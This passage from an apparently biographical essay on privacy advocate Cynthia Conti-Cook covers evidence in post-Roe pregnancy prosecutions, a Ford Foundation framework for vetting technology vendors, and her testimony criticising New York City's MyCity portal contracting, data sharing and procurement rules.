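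The piece also corrected the 2020 article's emphasis on period-tracking apps, which many people urged women to delete after the leak. Conti-Cook and Bertash thought that ordinary searches, messages and travel records were more likely to incriminate someone. Upturn reached the same view, and Wolfe pointed out that a user can log a false period.

### The forecast after Roe

Prosecutions continued and probably became more frequent. In *Pregnancy's Criminal Procedure Problem*, Bach, Song and Wasilczuk (2025) count over 400 prosecutions of pregnant people for their conduct during pregnancy since the ruling, or well over 100 a year. Jezebel cites an advocacy group's count of more than 1,250 between 2006 and 2020, or about 83 a year. The two counts may use different definitions of a case, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

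The court files give less support to the prediction about technology. Bach and colleagues write that much of the legal scholarship after the ruling predicted that digital surveillance would be the most pressing problem in these cases. They found instead that prosecutors more often than not relied on information from a healthcare setting. In several cases, police did use defendants' internet searches to show that they had looked for an abortion provider or method. Conti-Cook had described this use, but it was not the usual basis for a case.

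The best evidence on how such cases begin comes from If/When/How, a legal organisation that also defends people accused of ending their own pregnancies. For *Self-Care, Criminalized*, Huss, Diaz-Tello and Samari (2023) searched court records and news reports from 2000 to 2020. They found 61 people whom police had investigated or arrested for allegedly ending their own pregnancy or helping someone else do so. Health or social workers had alerted the police in 45 percent of the cases, and partners, parents, friends and other acquaintances in 26 percent, according to VICE. In Texas, a woman who was losing blood after taking pills told emergency room staff everything, and they called the police. In Idaho, a woman confided in a friend, who told his sister, who reported it.

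Digital evidence appeared in 10 of the 54 adult cases, or 19 percent. Police turned to it only after someone had reported the person, and the records of the 61 cases showed no sign that police had found anyone through geofencing, app monitoring or phone tapping. One woman's public social media post helped expose her, because an acquaintance saw it and later called the police.

The 19 percent figure is probably too low for today, because the study begins years before most people owned a smartphone. Public records also don't always show how an investigation started. Still, If/When/How knew of at least 11 later cases, and they followed the same pattern.

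The Nebraska case that many people took as proof of the new danger also began with a tip. In its account of the case, The 19th (2023) quoted the remark "Even with reams of consumer data, you need a tip." In April 2022, before Roe was overturned, a teenager allegedly ended her pregnancy with pills and disposed of the remains with help from her mother and a friend. Someone reported them, and police then obtained the teenager's Facebook messages from Meta, the site's owner. Her messages with her mother became key evidence, according to Yang, Young and Zor of PBS, and both were convicted in 2023. Roll Call (2023) reported that the daughter's felony was for disposing of the fetus.

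But the Nebraska case also supports part of Conti-Cook's argument. Huss and colleagues note that the demand to Meta concerned the possible death of an infant, and Meta said it had not known that the case involved an abortion. So even a company that had promised to resist abortion investigations would probably have handed over the messages.

Fisher's case had also begun in a hospital. Conti-Cook's article therefore explains how prosecutors strengthen a case they already have better than it explains how they find one. Encrypted messages can deprive a prosecutor of evidence, but they cannot stop a nurse from calling the police, so stronger rules on medical confidentiality would probably prevent more of these cases than rules on apps.

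Defence lawyers have had some success challenging the use of searches to prove intent. Moira Akers gave birth at home in Maryland in November 2018. She said the baby was stillborn, but prosecutors alleged she had asphyxiated him. They showed the jury searches from early in her pregnancy, including "rue tea for abortion", according to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *When a Woman's Questions About Her Right to Choose Is Proof* (2024). Abortion was legal for her when she made the searches. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder and child abuse in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to 30 years.

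An intermediate appeal court accepted the searches as relevant. In February 2025 the Supreme Court of Maryland disagreed, five to two, and ordered a new trial, The Baltimore Banner reported. Judge Booth (2025) wrote in *Moira E. Akers v. State of Maryland* that the question was whether searches about abortion could show an intent to kill or harm a newborn several months later. The majority held that they could not, and that the jury also should not have heard about Akers's lack of prenatal care, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Akers v. State of Maryland* (2025).

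An Arkansas appeal court had reasoned similarly in an earlier case that Huss and colleagues describe. Jurors took four minutes to convict a woman of concealing a birth, after prosecutors told them about her past abortions and the pills she had taken. The court reversed the conviction because that evidence was irrelevant to the charge, and defence lawyers in another state later relied on its decision. These rulings address the worry that jurors will read too much into a search. They help less when the charge is abortion itself, because a search for pills bears directly on whether someone intended to have one.

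Location tracking is closer to what Conti-Cook feared. LeBarron (2026) cites a June 2025 report that Illinois officials were investigating how licence-plate data had reached Texas police searching for a woman who had had an abortion. The police apparently already knew about the abortion and wanted the data to find her. LeBarron also cites Senator Ron Wyden's 2024 disclosure that someone had used phone data to target visitors to hundreds of reproductive health clinics with misleading messages about abortion. The known use was advertising, but the data could clearly identify patients on a large scale.

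States have responded with general privacy laws, rules for data brokers and protections for reproductive health data, the three categories in LeBarron's survey. These laws can limit what companies collect and sell, but they do much less to protect a woman who unlocks her own phone for a detective.

### A framework for vetting technology vendors

Conti-Cook's last major project at Ford was about the technology that foundations fund. Foundations often pay for pilots that a city or state may later adopt, such as a benefits app or a tool for the courts. She told Inside Philanthropy that she received many such pitches and had "learned the hard way" how many questions to ask. Grantees wanted funders to understand the possible harms. Some vendors also wanted written limits that they could cite if an agency asked for something too risky.

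The result was the Ford Foundation's *A Guiding Framework for Vetting Technology Vendors Operating in the Public Sector*, published in 2023. According to its credits, Conti-Cook "spearheaded" the project and Ford commissioned Taraaz, a research and advocacy group on technology and human rights, to carry it out. Roya Pakzad, the founder of Taraaz and lead author, did the research with Sarah Ariyan Sakha and David Liu. The people they consulted included critics of prison technology and people who build it.

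The framework lists 21 red flags in seven categories:

- how the project is supposed to do good (its "theory of change")
- how the vendor makes money and who funds it
- who runs the organisation and what rules it follows
- how the vendor designs, tests and maintains the product
- which outside suppliers and workers the product depends on
- how the vendor deals with public agencies, especially over data and secrecy
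- how far the people affected have a say in the product

Each red flag comes with an explanation and questions for the vendor, and most have a hypothetical example. In one, a company builds electronic transport tickets for City A, a "sanctuary city", which limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Undocumented residents can buy tickets there with less fear of surveillance. A year later the company wins a contract for a similar service in City B, which has a strict immigration policy. A record of someone's journeys that did little harm in City A could help the authorities in City B detain that person.

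The example illustrates red flag 8, the lack of a formal process for assessing and repairing harm. A programme officer would ask the company what unintended harm the product could cause and whether it would abandon the product if the harm were too great. If the company had studied only City A, it could not answer convincingly. The officer would also ask whether the company publishes its impact assessments, how passengers can report problems, and what the company is liable for.

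Under other red flags, the officer could ask what passengers can do if they don't want to use the ticketing app, and how the company has responded to government requests for data. If the company admitted that it keeps names and journeys for years and gives them to any agency that asks, the officer could make the grant conditional on anonymous tickets and early deletion of travel records. If the company refused, the officer would have a specific reason to deny the grant.

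The authors provided no score because they didn't want funders to treat the questions as a checklist. This makes sense when risks conflict, because a single number would hide the conflict. Under red flag 15, for example, they warn that a public agency can become trapped with one vendor if its systems cannot exchange data with others. On the same page, they warn that easy data exchange between police, immigration and welfare offices makes surveillance easier. But without a score or a minimum standard, two officers could ask the same questions and reach opposite decisions, and a funder who already likes a project can explain away the warnings.

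Some of the red flags are also very broad. Red flag 3 covers any product with "no prospect of policy, cultural, or systemic change", but a better form for food benefits might save thousands of people an afternoon each without changing any policy. Many of the questions also depend on what the vendor says about itself, although the suggested checks include testing the product independently and contacting the community groups that the vendor claims as supporters.

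Pakzad rejected the idea that the framework would discourage useful technology. She told Inside Philanthropy that public services need these tools and that the aim was to reduce their harms so that people could get the promised benefits. Conti-Cook hoped the framework would give funders and procurement officers "some confidence to say yes to technology". She also hoped Ford would use it to train new programme officers and other foundations would do the same. Neither the Inside Philanthropy article nor Ford's own summary, *A guiding framework to vetting public sector technology vendors*, names a grant or contract that the framework changed.

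## Research on government technology at the Surveillance Resistance Lab (from about 2023)

In August 2026, HRDAG still listed Conti-Cook as Director of Research & Policy at the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience, a post she probably still holds. According to her contributor page at the magazine Convergence, she leads the Center's Surveillance Resistance Lab work on digital public infrastructure, procurement and governments' changing use of technology. The Lab seems to be part of the Center, although in September 2024 she introduced herself to the New York City Council as the Lab's director of research and policy. She probably joined in 2023, because she was still at Ford that April and at the council hearing she described about a year of research on MyCity.

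Her best-documented work there concerns MyCity, New York City's online portal for services and benefits. The Ford framework listed questions for funders to ask before they paid for a pilot, but the city had already hired dozens of contractors for MyCity by the time she testified about it.

### What the city promised

During his 2021 campaign for mayor, Eric Adams said billions of dollars in services went unused because applying for them was too complicated and took too long. In January 2022 he merged the city's technology offices into one agency, the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), and announced MyCity. He chose Matthew Fraser, a former deputy commissioner in the NYPD's information technology bureau, to run the agency.

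The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the original plan for the MyCity portal. Residents would enter their details once to apply for several benefits. The system would suggest other benefits they might qualify for, and they could receive payments through a digital wallet. Such a portal would have been a real help, because people often had to give the same information to several programmes and some lost pay to attend interviews during the working week. For this reason, Kim Moscaritolo of the anti-hunger group Hunger Free America urged the council to fulfil "the promise of the MyCity portal".

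The city opened the first part of its MyCity portal, an application for child care subsidies, in March 2023. An official praised the application for asking only for necessary information (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Launches First Phase of MyCity Portal*, 2023). A business site with an AI chatbot followed that autumn, and a redesigned jobs site followed in March 2024.

These sites share a system called Common Services, which stores uploaded documents and each user's profile, which can include a Social Security number. In March 2023, OTI signed an agreement that gave it access to data from the agencies responsible for schools, homeless shelters, child welfare and public assistance, as Groz reported in *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025). Groz found no public mention of Common Services before the council hearing, a year and a half after the agreement.

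### Her testimony to the City Council

The council's technology committee held that hearing on 30 September 2024. Conti-Cook urged members to "stop, question, and assess" MyCity, a play on "stop, question and frisk", the NYPD's practice of stopping and searching people on the street. The website citymeetings.nyc, which transcribes the city's public meetings, published her statement as *Testimony by Cynthia Conti-Cook*.

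She argued that the city had decided MyCity's purpose and design "behind closed doors, by cops and corporate tech". The contracting records largely support her claim that this happened behind closed doors. The city had registered 97 contracts with 32 vendors and committed over $60 million, but OTI's representatives could not give a detailed breakdown, according to the New York City Council's *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024). Six months later, Groz could find no OTI document explaining how the contractors would build the portal or how they had spent the money.

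Much of the spending also went through channels that receive little outside review. By March 2025, companies had billed OTI over $73 million through delivery orders, which are purchases under large, long-term agreements the city has already signed. These orders have no spending cap, and agencies often do not register them with the comptroller, the city's chief auditor. Nearly all the other contractors received noncompetitive awards reserved for businesses owned by women or minorities.

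The evidence about "cops" is weaker. Fraser had come from the NYPD, but that does not show that the police shaped the design. Conti-Cook also relied on a news report from the previous week about an internal memo. In her answers to the committee, which citymeetings.nyc published as *Discussion on data collection and privacy concerns in MyCity portal* (2024), she said the memo indicated an intention to place NYPD officers in agencies across the city government. In her prepared statement, she said the NYPD was already doing so. The leaked plan gave the council good reason to ask questions, but it does not establish that any officers had been placed.

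People applying for child care or other benefits tell the city about their income, household and children. Conti-Cook's main warning was that if one system held all this without firm limits on its use, a police official working inside a civilian agency could get access to it, regardless of the data-sharing agreements. She feared "digital stop and frisk", with the greatest harm to immigrants, people with criminal records, and people receiving benefits, mental health care or addiction treatment. She gave no example of police using MyCity in this way. The New York Civil Liberties Union raised similar concerns about mental health, substance use and family data in *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Technology*.

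### The city's answer on police access

Earlier in the hearing, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the committee, asked Fraser whether OTI had a data-sharing agreement with the NYPD. He said it did not "at this moment", and joked that the police would have no use for the data unless they started running daycare centres. He also said that the system let each agency see only what its work required, and that a chief privacy officer outside any single agency oversaw the rules (citymeetings.nyc, *MyCity's role in agency-to-agency data sharing and NYPD involvement*, 2024). He said contractors had no direct access to residents' information beyond helping to transfer it between agencies (citymeetings.nyc, *Data sharing policies for MyCity vendors*, 2024). Applicants for child care could choose whether to share their data, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024).

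If the controls work as Fraser described, they address part of Conti-Cook's warning, because a police official with a desk at the child welfare agency would still need an account with the right permissions. But a later administration could change the permissions or sign an agreement with the NYPD, and Conti-Cook had stressed that the system would outlast the administration that built it.

The police can also seek data by subpoena, which requires no agreement. Groz found that the March 2023 agreement already described how law enforcement could subpoena information from MyCity instead of from the agency that had collected it. The agency would still have a chance to ask a court for a protective order. Adams's press office said in March 2025 that it had received no subpoenas or records requests for MyCity data. OTI did not answer Groz's questions about access by local police or federal immigration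 officials.

At another council hearing, in February 2025, Gutiérrez asked the NYPD how it would request data from MyCity. Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber said he was not familiar with the portal and would have to get back to her, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Questions about NYPD's potential access to MyCity portal data* (2025). His answer makes it less likely that the police were using the portal routinely, but it also means that a senior police official could not name any procedure or limit that would apply if they tried. Conti-Cook had complained of this at the September hearing, saying there was "no way for people to understand what the boundaries are".

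State legislators were meanwhile considering the One City Act, which would make it easier for city agencies to share data. The Adams administration backed the bill, and Groz reported that the Community Service Society of New York, an antipoverty group, supported it as a step towards evidence-based policymaking. The bill did not allow sharing for criminal investigations, but OTI wrote that law enforcement agencies could join data-sharing agreements for the bill's limited purposes. Privacy advocates warned that police might then use the data to enforce non-criminal city rules or to defend themselves in lawsuits. Conti-Cook told the committee that she had doubts about the enforcement of the city's existing privacy laws and worried that the bill would weaken them.

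### Automated decisions about benefits

Conti-Cook also made her clearest statements on government use of AI and other automated systems at this hearing. She said that automated systems were removing people from benefits they were entitled to and that fraud-detection algorithms were producing false accusations. She also objected to replacing experienced, unionised staff with algorithms that lack context and local knowledge. In her view, the central purpose should be to get benefits to the people who deserve them, and these systems replace that purpose with policing.

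When Gutiérrez asked whether this had happened elsewhere, Conti-Cook cited lawsuits in three states. In Arkansas, a system had cut the hours of home care that people could receive, and Idaho had faced a similar case over health care. In Michigan, she said, an automated system had been wrong in 95 percent of its fraud accusations. These cases show that a state can do serious damage by letting software decide who gets help, but they are less direct evidence about MyCity, which did not make such decisions.

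Some of the worry came from Fraser himself, who told the committee that agencies might one day use MyCity data to "promote healthier behavior", for example by treating someone's benefits differently if they bought water instead of soda. When Gutiérrez objected, Fraser called the idea theoretical. Adams's press office later told Groz that MyCity did not use AI. The office presumably meant that MyCity did not use AI for benefits, since the business site had offered an AI chatbot since 2023.

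The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that MyCity made too little use of applicants' information. It did not suggest benefits, and its child care form did not warn people whose income or child's age might make them ineligible. Families had submitted 140,760 applications by October 2025, and 46 percent were ineligible. OTI replied that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies and that software could not easily handle exceptions, such as those for homeless families or children with special needs. The comptroller answered that warning applicants does not amount to deciding their eligibility. A warning would avoid the harm Conti-Cook described as long as families could still apply and a caseworker still made the decision.

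Conti-Cook told Gutiérrez that a tool that only gives people information raises far fewer problems than one that collects it. She ended her prepared statement by asking how the city could use digital tools to improve access to benefits while keeping people's identities from police and data brokers.

### Looser rules for demonstration projects

A demonstration project lets a city agency try out a new product before deciding whether to buy more of it. On 19 September 2024, eleven days before the hearing, the city's Procurement Policy Board (2024) changed the rules for these projects. Conti-Cook told the council that the change made the projects even less transparent, and that a representative of the comptroller and a former chief procurement officer had both opposed it.

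The old rule required agencies to award any follow-up contract "competitively". The Procurement Policy Board (2024) removed that word and added that agencies could use any purchasing method its rules allowed. It explained that some agencies had misread the old wording as limiting them to formal competitive bids and proposals. The Board also opened demonstration projects to existing services in more fields, and its regulatory agenda for the year included longer contracts for these projects.

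Conti-Cook was concerned that a company could use a trial to gain exclusive access to the city's systems and data, which would give it an advantage over its rivals. She cited ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot-detection technology to police, as a company that had benefited from this kind of procurement, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on changes in procurement rules for demonstration projects* (2024). The risk is real because an agency that has spent a year fitting a product into its work has reason to keep it, and under the new wording the agency may not have to hold a competition first.

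However, the new rule does not explain how the city built MyCity, because OTI had signed most of the contracts before the rule existed and had mainly used other purchasing methods. Trials can also be worthwhile, because a short one with a clear test at the end lets an agency drop a bad product at little cost. MyCity, which cost $100 million, might have benefited from a few.

### What became of MyCity

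The comptroller's audit came out on 30 December 2025, two days before Adams left office. By then OTI had spent more than $100 million through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. It had paid one contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates, but it could not show the auditors that the contractor had delivered them. The benefits, jobs and business sections mostly sent people to existing websites, and there was no digital wallet. Only the child care section had improved the service for users.

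OTI disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. It argued that MyCity was never meant to replace the agencies' own websites and that the auditors had judged a flexible project by a rigid model. The first argument is hard to accept, because Adams had introduced the portal as a place to apply for services, track applications and store information. The child care section had some success. The Adams administration credited the portal with helping 43,000 families gain eligibility, although one child care provider told Groz that the old process had worked better.

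The audit strongly supports Conti-Cook's criticism of the contracting. It cannot settle the dispute over police access, because the auditors examined whether MyCity simplified services and tracked agencies' performance. But their findings weaken the city's case for pooling the data. Residents had accepted some privacy risk in return for simpler applications, and they had received very little of that benefit outside child care.

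Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and within weeks announced that he would shut down the chatbot. Reporters had found in 2024 that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. The auditors found in 2025 that it still gave different answers to the same question. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

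The future of the rest of the portal is less clear. OTI had told the auditors that it would welcome a review of MyCity against the new administration's priorities. In April 2026 the city announced an online map for finding child care (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Launches First of Its Kind Child Care Website* (2026)). In July it announced five teams of technologists who would work alongside city agencies, the first on a complaint portal for consumers who have trouble cancelling subscriptions (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026)). Using its own technologists could reduce the city's dependence on contractors, but would not by itself limit who can see the data MyCity already holds.

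### Trade secrets, HRDAG and a book

Contractors can also keep the workings of a public system secret. Conti-Cook wrote a chapter on fighting trade secrets in the public sector for *Feminist Cyberlaw*, a 2024 collection from the University of California Press. A trade secret is information valuable to a business because competitors do not have it. If a defendant asks to examine the software behind a piece of evidence or a risk score, its maker can object that disclosure would destroy the secret. A judge may then refuse the request, or allow an expert to inspect the software under an order not to reveal it.

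The best-known case involved COMPAS, the risk score in the ProPublica dispute. Eric Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge his score because the company behind it would not reveal how it weighted the factors. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld his sentence but required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including this secrecy.

Members of the public are in a weaker position than defendants. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency withhold trade secrets if releasing them would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that also testified about MyCity, told the council it should not let private firms use corporate secrecy laws to avoid disclosure in public projects.

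Vendors reply that they have invested in their products and that rivals could copy code released through a records request. That is a fair reason not to publish everything, but it does not justify withholding the code from a defendant's expert, who can examine it under a court order. A city could also avoid much of the conflict by requiring access for independent testers before it signs a contract, while it can still refuse the deal.

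Conti-Cook joined HRDAG's advisory board in March 2025. She and HRDAG statistician Kristian Lum had published *Layers of Bias* more than six years earlier. She also has a contract with the publisher One Signal for a book on digital technology, the law and the state's use of force. HRDAG still described the book as in progress in August 2026.
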